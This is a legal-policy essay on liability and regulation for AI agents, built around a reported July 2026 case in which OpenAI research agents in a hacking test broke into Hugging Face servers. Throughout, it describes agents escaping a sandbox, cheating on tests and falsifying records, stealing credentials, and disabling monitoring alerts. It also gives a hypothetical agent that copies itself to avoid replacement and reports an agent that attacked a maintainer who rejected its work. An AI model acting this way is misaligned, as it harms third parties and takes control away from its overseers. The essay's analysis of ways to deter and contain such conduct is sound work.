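The employment rule works badly for an agent that pursues its own goals. Weil expects that a company would escape vicarious liability if its model misbehaved while pursuing a goal that it had learned in training but that its developers had not intended. Suppose an agent assigned to sort invoices breaks into a stranger's server to store a copy of itself, because it has learned to avoid being replaced. The stranger would have a weaker claim than someone harmed by an agent that cheated on a test, even though the break-in is more alarming.

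The reason for excusing employers doesn't apply to developers. Skelton was pursuing a personal vendetta, whereas a developer has a part in forming all of its model's goals. OpenAI, for example, had unintentionally rewarded some of the shortcuts behind the July attack. If a court treated every unintended goal as the model's own, a developer could reduce its liability by showing how badly its training had gone. The developer would also hold most of the evidence about the model's goals. Weil himself prefers strict liability, partly because a substantial risk can remain even after reasonable precautions.

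One way to avoid this problem is to drop the scope limit. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a post on an online forum, proposes treating whatever a deployed model does as the deploying company's own act, so the law would treat OpenAI itself as having hacked Hugging Face. Where an offence requires intent, the model's intent would count even if nobody at the company had any.

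That resembles existing American law, under which courts have attributed employees' intent to companies since a 1909 Supreme Court case about a railway. But employees, unlike AI systems, know that they can go to prison, which gives a well-run company some help in preventing crimes. The proposal also puts all the liability on the deployer. If AISI counted as the deployer in the British incident, it would be responsible for habits that other organisations had trained into the models.

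### Autonomous drift

Yao's paper, written before the July break-in, gives a more detailed account of when an agent has gone outside its assigned job. It describes "autonomous drift", in which an agent changes its intermediate goals or takes unvetted steps without checking with its user. The main example is a companion chatbot that gradually starts encouraging a vulnerable user to harm himself, although he never asked it to.

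Yao compares drift to an employee's frolic rather than a detour, a small departure such as a delivery driver stopping for coffee. The user is not liable for an agent's frolic. The developer is strictly liable instead, because it designed a product that could drift and had no mechanism for checking its course.

Yao would have courts distinguish drift from an unauthorised method by examining the log of the harmful step. They would ask whether a human had set an overall goal, whether a chain of smaller goals or actions connected that goal to the step, and whether the step was within the agent's permissions. They would also ask whether the agent had crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by affecting a third party.

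In one real case, a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. He hadn't authorised that, but the sponsorship was a means to the goal he had set, so Yao does not count it as drift.

Most of the Hugging Face attack would lead to the same result. OpenAI had told the agents to capture flags, and they entered Hugging Face without permission, hoping its records would help them appear to have captured them. The agents that accepted experiments likely to ruin their own chances are harder to classify, because they may have adopted the group's success as a new goal that no human had approved.

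Yao's answer for drift could leave the victim of an internal test with nobody to sue. OpenAI was both the user and the developer. As the user, it would escape liability because the agents had drifted, and as the developer, it could argue that product liability does not cover a model it never sold. The best solution is not to excuse a user that is also the developer. Yao excuses users because they did not endorse the agent's course of action and did not know its goals had changed, but that is a poor excuse for the company that designed the agent and could have built in a check.

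### Standards that do not depend on the agent's purpose

Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in a 2024 article, *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, that AI programs act on people's behalf but lack intentions in the human sense. They proposed that courts apply objective standards, such as reasonable care, or presume that an actor intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. Liability would then depend much less on an AI agent's intentions, and the people and organisations that use the programs would be responsible for the result. They also argued that a company should not get a lower standard of care by replacing a human employee with software.

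This approach avoids the question of whether the agents were serving OpenAI or themselves, but it requires deciding whose foresight matters. The agents planned their entry into Hugging Face, but it is much less clear whether OpenAI could have foreseen it. Ayres and Balkin ultimately treat standards for AI programs as standards for the people who implement them, so Hugging Face would probably again have to prove what OpenAI should have done.

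In *The Phantom Agent*, a 2026 paper that Voss summarises, Daniel Gervais and John Nay argue instead that legal intent has always been partly a way of deciding who must answer for an act. They say courts can attribute an AI agent's acts to the people behind it without making the agent a legal person. Voss finds this convincing but says no existing law attributes acts this way.

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose using an AI system's features as evidence about the humans responsible for it. The system's pursuit of goals would help show their intent, its ability to predict outcomes would help show their foresight, and its safety features would help show how much care they took. The safety features seem the most useful here. The design of the sandbox is some evidence of OpenAI's care, while the model's skill at planning a break-in doesn't show that anyone at the company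 foresaw this one.

### Roman rules on masters and slaves

Roman law denied enslaved people legal personality but could still hold masters liable for enslaved people's business dealings and wrongs. This is a counterexample to the objection by Voss, a software developer rather than a lawyer, that the law could treat a company as employing an AI agent only by making the agent a person. The comparison is only about liability, and it does not make Roman law's treatment of human beings as property any less unjust.

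Mukherjee and Chang describe two of the Roman rules on a master's liability for his slave's business dealings. If the master had ordered a transaction, he owed the whole debt. If the slave was managing a *peculium*, a fund or other property that the master had set aside for him, creditors could recover from the master only up to its value.

For wrongs such as theft, Roman law gave the master a choice between paying the damages and surrendering the slave to the victim. The jurist Gaius explained that it would be unfair for a master to lose more than the slave himself because of the slave's wrongdoing. But a master who had known about the wrong and could have prevented it had to pay in full.

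The rule on orders does not help Hugging Face, since nobody ordered the break-in. The peculium would suit a shopping agent much better than this case. A customer could give the agent a $500 fund, and a shop that knew the limit could decide whether to deal with the agent. Hugging Face never chose to deal with OpenAI's agents, so it would be unfair to cap what it could recover at the size of a fund. The cap would also encourage companies to keep the funds small.

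Surrender makes little sense for software, because OpenAI could hand over one copy of its research model and keep another. The victim would also receive a model that is good at breaking into computers. The exception for masters who knew is more promising. A modern version could cap a developer's liability but remove the cap if staff had known what the agents were doing and failed to stop them. That could discourage developers from checking what their agents were doing. A legislature could remove the cap whenever a developer *should* have known, but claimants would then have to argue about negligence again.

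### Authority, supervision, records and revocation

Human agents owe their principal duties to follow instructions, stay within their authority and take care. Outsiders benefit from these duties mainly because a principal who may have to pay for an agent's wrongs has a reason to supervise him. Employers also owe outsiders a direct duty of reasonable care in hiring, supervising and retaining staff. A haulage firm that keeps a driver after several drunken crashes is liable for its own carelessness when he crashes again.

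The operator of an AI agent should likewise start by giving it only the passwords, network access and money that its task requires. This would not have been enough at OpenAI, whose agents obtained access that nobody had given them.

Yao proposes supervising agents by having them describe each high-risk step and wait for a human to approve it. High-risk steps include those that are irreversible, affect a third party, cost a significant amount or have legal consequences. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code already have settings that require approval for commands and network requests, but Yao points out that such checks address technical risks and may miss legal ones. A software maintainer reported that in February 2026 a coding agent published a personal attack on him after he rejected its work. Its operator had reportedly let it write a blog without reviewing the posts.

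Yao accepts that people may get used to approval requests and stop reading them, and no practical number of staff could have approved every step that hundreds of agents took at OpenAI. An agent that ignores a prohibition may also not ask for permission, so software outside its control has to block any step that needs approval until someone approves it.

The operator also needs records that the agent cannot alter. If the company that controls the logs fails to keep them, Yao would let a court draw conclusions against the company or shift the burden of proof.

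Revocation means withdrawing an agent's authority. When a firm dismisses a purchasing manager, it also has to tell its suppliers, because a supplier who has not heard may still be entitled to rely on her orders. The operator of an AI agent would cancel its credentials and notify the services it used. But an operator can revoke only what it granted. OpenAI could stop its agents from running, but only Hugging Face could cancel the credentials they had stolen from it.

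### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

The AI AGENT Act, a bill from Democratic Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, would write several of these duties into American law for AI agents that act for consumers. Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Under the bill, people could appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop, book travel or manage accounts for them, and large online platforms would have to give the agent access on the same terms as the user.

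The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Mark Warner's office lists the duties an agent would have under the June draft. The agent would have to follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records. It could not benefit itself at the user's expense, or pass its authority to another agent without the user's specific consent. Users could revoke its authority and have the platform informed. Nobody could waive these duties. Companies providing the agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could deregister repeat offenders.

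The bill uses the language of agency law but places much less liability on the provider than an employer bears. It places the duties on the agent and requires the provider only to take "reasonable measures" to make sure the agent complies, whereas an employer who has taken every reasonable measure can still have to pay for an employee's wrong.

Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user. It would therefore not determine whether the man with the Davos sponsorship owed 24,000 francs. Under ordinary agency law, he would be bound if he had authorised the payment or had led the organisers to believe that the agent could agree to it. The bill also doesn't allocate the loss among the user, the seller, the platform and the provider when an agent acts without authority.

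The draft would give outsiders even less protection. An agent would owe its duties mostly to its user, not to a hotel whose booking system it hacked. Platforms could block an agent for security reasons, but that would come too late for the first victim. The draft only tells the FTC to develop proposals on harm to businesses and the government from fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake".

The bill would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's agents were taking a test rather than acting for a consumer. Warner's separate Secure AI Development Act comes closer to covering it, since it would require secure testing of advanced models before release.

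## The system as a dangerous thing that its keeper must contain

A person who keeps a tiger has to pay if it gets out and mauls someone, even if the cage was good. The victim does not have to prove that the keeper was careless or that the tiger did anything legally wrong. A similar rule would help Hugging Face, because employer liability requires a wrong by the worker and an AI agent cannot commit one. The rule would also greatly weaken the autonomy defence, since a keeper is supposed to prevent a dangerous thing from getting out by itself.

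Judges made these rules for water, animals and explosives, long before computers existed. The rules mostly protect people, land and physical property, and courts in England and Australia have cut back the broadest of them.

### A flooded mine

In 1860 a Lancashire mill owner, John Rylands, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site and failed to seal them properly. The water broke through and flooded Thomas Fletcher's nearby coal mine. Rylands knew nothing about the shafts and had not been careless, but Fletcher sued him and won.

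In *Rylands v Fletcher*, Justice Blackburn decided that someone who brings onto his land a thing likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". When the House of Lords upheld the decision in 1868, Lord Cairns added that the use of the land had to be "non-natural", which later judges took to mean unusual.

The original rule would suit Anthropic's case well. Anthropic's models reached the internet because of a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular, but Rylands was liable even though his contractors had made the mistake. A keeper can avoid liability when a stranger causes the escape in a way the keeper could not have foreseen. In 1913, for example, the occupier of an office building did not have to pay after someone blocked an upstairs washbasin and left the tap running, which flooded a tenant below. An AI agent could hardly count as the stranger in its own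 escape, just as a tiger's owner would still be liable if the tiger opened its own cage.

English judges have since made the rule very hard to use. In 1946 the House of Lords rejected a claim by an inspector injured by a shell that exploded inside a munitions factory, because nothing had escaped from it. In 1993 it decided that a tannery was not liable for solvent that had seeped into a water company's borehole, because nobody could have foreseen that kind of damage when the spills happened. In 2003 it kept the rule but confined it to exceptionally dangerous and unusual uses of land, and to damage to land or rights over it. Lord Hoffmann remarked that counsel could not find a reported case since the Second World War in which anyone had won under the rule.

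If Hugging Face sued in London, it could make a good argument that the tests were exceptionally dangerous and that OpenAI should have foreseen some kind of computer intrusion. But the rule does not protect computers as such, and a company that rents its servers may have no land that the agents could have damaged.

Whether the model escaped in the required sense is also doubtful. In 2012 the Court of Appeal rejected a claim over a fire that had spread from a tyre-fitter's workshop, because the fire had left the premises but the tyres he stored there had not. Similarly, the commands of OpenAI's research model left the company's machines, but nobody has reported that a copy of the model did.

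Australia has dropped the rule. In 1994 its High Court considered a case in which a contractor's welding set light to insulating material in a Tasmanian cold store, and the fire ruined another company's frozen vegetables. The court absorbed *Rylands* into the ordinary law of negligence. The building's owner still lost, because the court held that someone who brings in a dangerous activity cannot pass on the duty of care by hiring a contractor. If Anthropic's models had broken into an Australian company, that company would have to prove that someone was careless, but carelessness by Irregular might be enough.

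### Tigers, elephants and dogs

Blackburn compared the water that escaped from Rylands's reservoir to straying cattle, whose owner had to pay for the crops they ate. The law on dangerous animals has lasted better than the rule he based on it.

The keeper of an animal from a wild species is strictly liable for the harm it does, whatever he knows about that individual animal. In 1957 an English judge, Patrick Devlin, applied this rule to a trained circus elephant that was frightened by a small dog and knocked down a booth with people inside. Devlin accepted that this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but he still held the circus liable because elephants as a species are dangerous.

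The keeper of a dog or a horse is strictly liable only if he knew, or in American law had reason to know, that the particular animal was dangerous in a way unusual for its kind. People often call this the "one-bite rule", which is misleading, because an owner whose dog regularly lunges at people can know it is dangerous before it bites anyone. Some legislatures, including California's, go further and make a dog's owner liable for a bite even if the dog had never shown any sign of viciousness.

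Treating AI models as a wild species would be too crude, because a model's danger depends on its task and setup much more than a tiger's does. The same model might sort a dentist's invoices and attack practice targets on the same day, and the instructions and software around it can greatly change how often it attacks infrastructure.

The rule for dogs fits better, because it would make liability depend on what the developer had learned about the system. OpenAI knew before July that GPT-5.5 had cheated in the ExploitGym paper's tests. But GPT-5.5 was an earlier model, so OpenAI did not yet know from this that a later model would do the same. The June alert about agents with a route into the network is stronger evidence. If those agents ran on the research model that later led the attack, OpenAI had already seen signs that this model might escape.

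A rule that depends on knowledge lets a developer reduce its liability by not looking. The American "reason to know" standard only partly solves this. It covers a kennel owner who refuses to open the incident book, but a claimant will find less evidence against an owner who never kept one. The American animal rules also cover only physical harm, so they would do little for someone whose private data an agent had read.

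### The American test for abnormally dangerous activities

American courts extended the idea from things to activities, such as blasting. Section 520 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous:

- a high degree of risk of some harm to other people, their land or their movable property;
- the likelihood that the harm will be great;
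- the inability to eliminate the risk through reasonable care;
- the extent to which the activity is not a matter of common usage;
- the inappropriateness of the activity to the place where it happens; and
- the extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The judge weighs these factors together rather than counting them. If the activity qualifies, whoever carries it on is strictly liable for the kind of harm that makes it dangerous.

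Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* that advanced AI qualifies as ultrahazardous because it creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. But "advanced AI" covers too many activities for one answer. A judge should consider what OpenAI was doing in July, when it was testing the hacking ability of models with what it called "reduced cyber refusals" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*).

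The known risk per run varies widely. AISI recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%) after deliberately giving the models internet access. Anthropic found that its models had got into three organisations' systems across 141,006 runs. Because a developer may start tens of thousands of agents, even a tiny risk per run can become a high risk across a whole programme.

The risk must also be to people or property, and as in negligence and product claims, it is doubtful whether hacked servers qualify. In 2003 the California Supreme Court rejected Intel's trespass claim against a former employee who had sent mass emails to its staff, because the emails had not damaged the company's computers or impaired how they worked. Hugging Face could distinguish its case by pointing to the machines it had to rebuild. Porcaro accepts that the doctrine has traditionally covered physical harm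 rather than stolen data, but thinks courts could stretch it or state legislatures could change it.

The **severity** factor favours Hugging Face. The actual damage was modest, but a court would consider the harm that could foreseeably have occurred, as in a product case.

**Whether care can eliminate the risk** is likely to be the deciding factor. In 1990 a federal appeals court considered a railway tank car that had leaked a toxic, flammable chemical near Chicago. The clean-up cost nearly $1 million. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability to the company that had shipped the chemical, because careful maintenance and handling could have prevented the leak, and negligence law could deal with anyone who failed to take that care.

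OpenAI could make the same argument, since it could have removed the connection for installing software, as a claimant in a product case would point out. The easier the agents were to contain, the stronger Hugging Face's negligence claim becomes, but the weaker its argument that testing them is abnormally dangerous. OpenAI would also be in an awkward position, because soon after its models had escaped it would have to argue that reasonable care can contain them. Henson (2024) argues in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* that strict liability suits AI partly because its creators admit that they do not know what it can do. That supports the view that some risk will remain, but it applies less to a test that a company could run on a sealed network.

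**Common usage.** Driving is dangerous, but nearly everyone does it, so courts apply negligence rather than strict liability. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan points out that under the newer *Restatement (Third)*, common usage rules out strict liability altogether, rather than merely counting against it. Very few organisations test advanced models for hacking ability with their refusals reduced. Weil argues that training and deploying frontier models is not common usage either, because it takes so much computing power. Ramakrishnan expects this argument to weaken as more developers build models with dangerous abilities. He may be right about using such models, but testing them with reduced refusals could stay unusual for much longer.

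Strict liability depends partly on where an activity takes place, so blasting in a desert is less likely to qualify than blasting in a city. For software, the nearest equivalent to place is what the machine can reach. Running a test on machines with no outside connection is like blasting in a desert, while running one on machines with a route to the internet is like blasting in a city. This factor favours strict liability for the tests OpenAI ran, and it gives developers a reason to move their tests to isolated machines.

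**Value to the community.** This factor would help OpenAI most, because nearly everyone benefits from finding out what a model can do before its release. A judge might reply that the community gained nothing from the route to the internet.

A court would probably decline to apply strict liability to the July break-in, mainly because OpenAI could reasonably have prevented it. Strict liability would be more useful against a developer that took every known precaution to contain its test and still lost control of the agents, because a negligence claim would fail.

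Courts have generally refused to treat selling a dangerous item, such as a gun, as abnormally dangerous, because they see the danger as coming from the buyer's use of it. That reasoning protects many companies, but it would not protect OpenAI, which was the user in the July tests. Porcaro suggests making the user and the company hosting the model jointly and severally liable, which means that a victim could recover the whole loss from either. In a case like the British one, anyone who suffered a loss could then sue AISI or the model's host without first working out how to divide the blame.

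### Weil's case for strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. A developer that has to pay for every escape has a reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of, and to give up activities whose dangers outweigh their benefits.

Strict liability would also remove a problem of proof. In a negligence case, a claimant harmed by a model whose developer skipped a safety test must show that the test would have prevented the harm, perhaps by leading the developer to add a safeguard. Weil thinks this will often be difficult because nobody can trace the cause through the inside of a model. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when a defendant was clearly careless and the carelessness made that kind of harm more likely.

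A further problem for Weil is that a developer cannot pay ordinary damages for the worst disasters. If an AI system destroyed a large part of the economy, the victims could take everything the developer owned and still recover only a small part of their losses. It therefore has little financial reason to care whether a disaster costs ten times the developer's assets or a thousand times.

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes collecting some of this money early through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation for the claimant's loss, normally for outrageous conduct. The AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) describes the idea as letting people sue over "nearly catastrophic" events.

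Suppose that for every 100 small escapes, one $100 billion disaster is likely, and that the developer could not pay that much. A court could add $1 billion to the damages for each small escape, so that the developer would face the expected cost of the disaster before it happened. A court might treat the July break-in as one of these small escapes, but it would need some evidence of how often such events lead to something much worse, and nobody has good figures for that.

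The proposal would also need a change in the law. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the claimant's loss would rarely be constitutional. If an escape did $1 million of damage, $1 billion in punitive damages would be a thousand times the loss. Weil would also add insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous abilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

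A developer might also respond by preventing the small escapes without making the large ones less likely. OpenAI, for instance, could block its agents from reaching Hugging Face without changing the training that had rewarded shortcuts. The discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* accepts this objection and answers that punitive damages should depend heavily on whether preventing the small harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. That is sensible in principle, but a jury would find it very hard to estimate. Weil also concedes that the scheme can deter only disasters that have smaller, more likely versions. It would do little about a system that behaved perfectly until it caused a catastrophe.

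### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes a developer pay for all the harm its models do, while other people receive much of the benefit. Suppose a chatbot for doctors suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and a patient dies. If the developer had to pay in every such case, it might withdraw a chatbot that saved many more patients than it harmed. Weil would rather subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could design subsidies precise enough to make a developer offer each useful ability.

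This argument is strong for released models, which people use in countless ways. It is weaker for an internal hacking test, because Hugging Face got nothing from the test that led to a break-in on its servers. The public may still benefit from what a developer learns, but a court or legislature would have to estimate only that one benefit instead of thousands.

Ramakrishnan and Weil also disagree about whether the decision to run a dangerous activity can itself be negligent. In a July 2026 paper that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil argues that courts look only at precautions, so a developer escapes liability if no known precaution would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan answers that going ahead despite a large remaining risk can be careless. He cites a 1951 English case about a cricket ball hit out of a ground, in which Lord Reid said that if cricket could not be played there without substantial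 risk, "it should not be played there at all". The cricket club won because the risk was small. Ramakrishnan is right that courts can reason this way, but a jury may find it much easier to fault a missing safeguard than a whole research programme.

He does think that negligence law needs two changes. Courts should recognise a duty to take care that a model does not do things that would be serious wrongs or crimes if a person did them, even when the loss is only financial. They should also let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction, without expert testimony about what the developer did wrong. A bolder version of this second change would make the developer prove that it had been careful.

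These changes would help Hugging Face considerably, even though its losses are mostly financial. It could put the break-in before a jury, and OpenAI would have to explain its precautions or risk losing. But OpenAI could still win by persuading the jury that it had been careful, which would not be a defense under strict liability.

### An invented testing programme

The choice of rule could change what a developer does. Suppose, for example, that a programme of hacking tests is worth $3 million a year to the developer and nothing to anyone else. Each year there is a 2% chance that agents escape and do $300 million of damage to outsiders, so the expected damage is $6 million a year. A precaution costing $1 million a year would halve the chance of escape and reduce the expected damage to $3 million.

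With the precaution, the tests produce $3 million, minus $1 million for the precaution and $3 million in expected damage, a net loss of $1 million. Without it, they produce $3 million minus $6 million in expected damage, a net loss of $3 million. Everyone taken together would be best off if the developer did not run the tests.

The table gives the expected yearly result of each choice in millions of dollars.

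| Choice | Everyone together | Developer under negligence | Developer under strict liability | Developer under strict liability with $80m in assets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No tests | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tests without the precaution | −3 | −3 | −3 | +1.4 |
| Tests with the precaution | −1 | +2 | −1 | +1.2 |

Under a negligence rule, the developer should take the precaution, because it costs $1 million and prevents $3 million of expected damage. If it does, it is not liable for an escape. It runs the tests and keeps $2 million a year, while outsiders still bear $3 million of expected damage.

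Under strict liability, the developer pays for any escape. The programme would lose it $1 million a year if it took the precaution and $3 million if it didn't, so it cancels the programme.

The result changes if the developer has only $80 million to pay for the harm. Without the precaution, its expected payment is 2% of $80 million, or $1.6 million, which leaves it $1.4 million ahead. With the precaution, its expected payment falls to $0.8 million, but the precaution costs $1 million, so it ends up only $1.2 million ahead. It therefore runs the tests without the precaution, and the net loss to everyone is $3 million. Negligence would work better here, because the developer would still take the precaution to keep $2 million rather than $1.4 million.

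Under strict liability, the precaution would be financially worthwhile for a developer only if it had more than $100 million in assets, and the developer would have a reason to run the tests unless it had at least $200 million. A large company could pay $300 million, but the same problem arises when the possible harm is larger.

In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer worth $5 billion could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion. Basic safety measures cost $10 million and leave a 1% risk, advanced measures cost $50 million and leave 0.5%, and comprehensive measures cost $200 million and leave 0.1%. Under strict liability, the basic measures are cheapest for the developer, at $10 million plus an expected payment of $50 million, but the comprehensive measures are far better for everyone else.

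Ramakrishnan says that negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the better measures. His figures support this for the advanced measures, since spending $50 million to avoid liability is cheaper than the $60 million total, but not for the comprehensive ones. A developer that thought only about money would adopt the basic measures and risk bankruptcy rather than spend $200 million. Negligence addresses this problem better than strict liability, but neither rule solves it.

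### What the arithmetic assumes

The result under negligence holds only if the court doesn't ask whether the developer should have run the tests at all. If a judge followed Ramakrishnan's reading of the cricket case, the developer would be careless to run a programme whose expected damage and precautions together cost more than the programme was worth. The developer would then cancel the tests under either rule.

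The example also assumes that a developer that skipped the precaution would have to pay the whole $300 million, but it might not. The precaution halves the chance of escape, so after an escape there is only an even chance that it would have prevented it. A claimant normally has to show that carelessness *more likely than not* caused the loss. If a court applied that test strictly, the claimant would lose, and the developer could save $1 million by skipping the precaution. Weil's worry about proof therefore matters a great deal here, as does judges' willingness to relax the rule.

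Strict liability works in the example only because victims find out who harmed them. If they could trace only half of the escapes, a wealthy developer's expected payment with the precaution would fall from $3 million to $1.5 million, and the developer would run the tests at a profit of $0.5 million. This assumption is plausible, since the organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing.

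Nobody knows the chance of escape for a real programme either. Before July a developer might have guessed 0.1% instead of 2%. At 0.1%, the expected damage would be only $0.3 million, so the precaution would not be worth its cost and the tests would look well worth running under both rules.

### Whether strict liability penalises safety testing

The most questionable assumption is that the tests benefit only the developer. If they also produced warnings worth $2 million a year to other people, running them with the precaution would leave society $1 million better off overall. Under strict liability, the developer would still cancel them, because it would pay for the damage and receive none of the extra benefit. The objection that strict liability penalises safety testing is therefore sound when the tests mainly help others.

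The argument is less convincing when the lessons help the developer avoid its own liability. Suppose the $2 million came from preventing harm by the finished model, and the developer was strictly liable for that harm too. Testing would then save it $2 million in expected payments, so it would run the tests with the precaution. A legislature that imposed strict liability on tests but not on released models would instead give developers a reason to test less and release sooner.

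Testing also produces evidence, and Ramakrishnan thinks that any kind of liability can discourage companies from looking for it. A document warning that a model might escape could help a claimant prove that the developer knew of the danger and might lead to punitive damages. Under negligence, the developer can use its testing to show that it was careful. Under strict liability, careful testing is no defence, and evidence that the model caused the harm becomes more valuable to claimants because they have fewer other things to prove. But a developer's knowledge matters less to ordinary compensation under strict liability, which removes one reason to avoid recording it.

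According to Axios, Ryan Calo thinks negligence can still push AI companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Ramakrishnan is less confident that liability can do this alone. He suggests that legislatures make a developer that harms someone pay extra damages if it did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or did not hire independent experts to investigate such risks. A developer would then have a reason to examine its logs even if it feared what it might find.

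In 2024 Ramakrishnan wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that detailed AI regulation might be premature and that tort law was the better way to start. He has since changed his mind because dangerous abilities are emerging. He now wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks before anyone is harmed, with independent parties checking their work. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would instead rely mainly on liability. The $80 million developer is a good reason to prefer Ramakrishnan's approach, because a company that cannot pay for the harm it might do needs someone to check its precautions before it starts the test.

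## The system as infrastructure: duties on the laboratory and the network around it

Regulators check precautions at chemical plants and power grids in advance, but liability rules do not give anyone the job of checking an AI laboratory's precautions before a test starts. This is one reason people propose treating AI as "infrastructure". The word has three meanings in this debate, and each puts duties on different people. A laboratory can be a hazardous facility, like a chemical plant. A model can be a service that hospitals and banks depend on, like electricity. The systems that identify AI agents can be infrastructure in the same way as number plates and company registers.

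### The laboratory as a hazardous facility

An American plant that holds more than 2,500 pounds of chlorine has to plan for a leak and file the plan with the federal government. If ten pounds escape within a day, the plant has to report it immediately, even if the gas drifts over an empty field. These duties fall on whoever runs the site, and applying them doesn't require deciding what kind of thing chlorine is.

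A similar rule for AI laboratories would avoid most of the arguments about the Hugging Face break-in. A regulator would not have to decide whether the agents were tools or something like staff, whether OpenAI had sold anything, or whose purposes the agents were serving. The autonomy defence would fail, because the operator's duty would be to contain the system, and an escape would breach that duty even if the system acted on its own.

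An inspector would also check what the safeguards are. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, notes testimony to Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. Unlike a tank that holds gas in a chemical plant, written instructions do not physically prevent escape.

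The boundary of an AI facility is harder to define than that of a fenced chemical plant. Anthropic ran its tests in an environment that Irregular supplied, and AISI ran models that other organisations had trained. Facility rules also suit a test much better than a released model running for thousands of customers.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the first American law of this kind, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train a "frontier model", which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Like the chlorine rule, this threshold depends on quantity. It applies whether or not the model is for sale, so the law almost certainly covers the research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

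Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must address catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. These developers must also send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), normally every three months.

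These duties are well aimed at what went wrong in July. The duty to report is much weaker, because it applies only to a "critical safety incident", which the statute defines as any of the following:

- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), if this "results in death or bodily injury";
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
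- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"; or
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" in place, except in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

OpenAI lost control of its agents, but the break-in injured nobody, so the items that require death or bodily injury do not apply.

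The item on catastrophic risk fits the agents' conduct but not the amount of harm. The statute's list of dangerous conduct includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But the item applies only if the risk is that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. If Hugging Face spent $5 million on recovery, to take an invented figure, that would be 0.5% of the financial threshold.

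The item on deception comes closest. Its exclusion covers only tests designed to bring out deception of the developer, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The state could point out that the agents disguised their cheating and sometimes falsified records of their commands. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, not the systems guarding the sandbox, and that they got out through a software flaw. The state would also have to show that the deception itself made a disaster materially more likely.

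SB 53 therefore very probably did not require a report. A later discovery might come closer to meeting the definition. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If they did this through deception, outside a test meant to provoke it, the remaining question would be how much the risk had increased.

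### What a report would have achieved

If SB 53 had applied to the break-in, OpenAI would have had to tell Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it, by about 4 August. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. The deadline could have mattered more in the Medicare case, where OpenAI had a record of the incident at least four weeks before it told the Australian agency. But the report would have gone to an office in California, and the statute does not require anyone to tell the victim. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, and from 2027 Cal OES will publish only anonymised yearly summaries.

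Victims can also file reports themselves. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal that accepts reports from the public as well as developers. Hugging Face could have used the portal on 16 July, but it did not yet know which model had attacked it.

KQED points out that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches but has no public disclosure rule for AI companies whose models escape. If escaped agents stole a company's customer data, the company could have to disclose the theft, while the agents' developer would not have to disclose anything.

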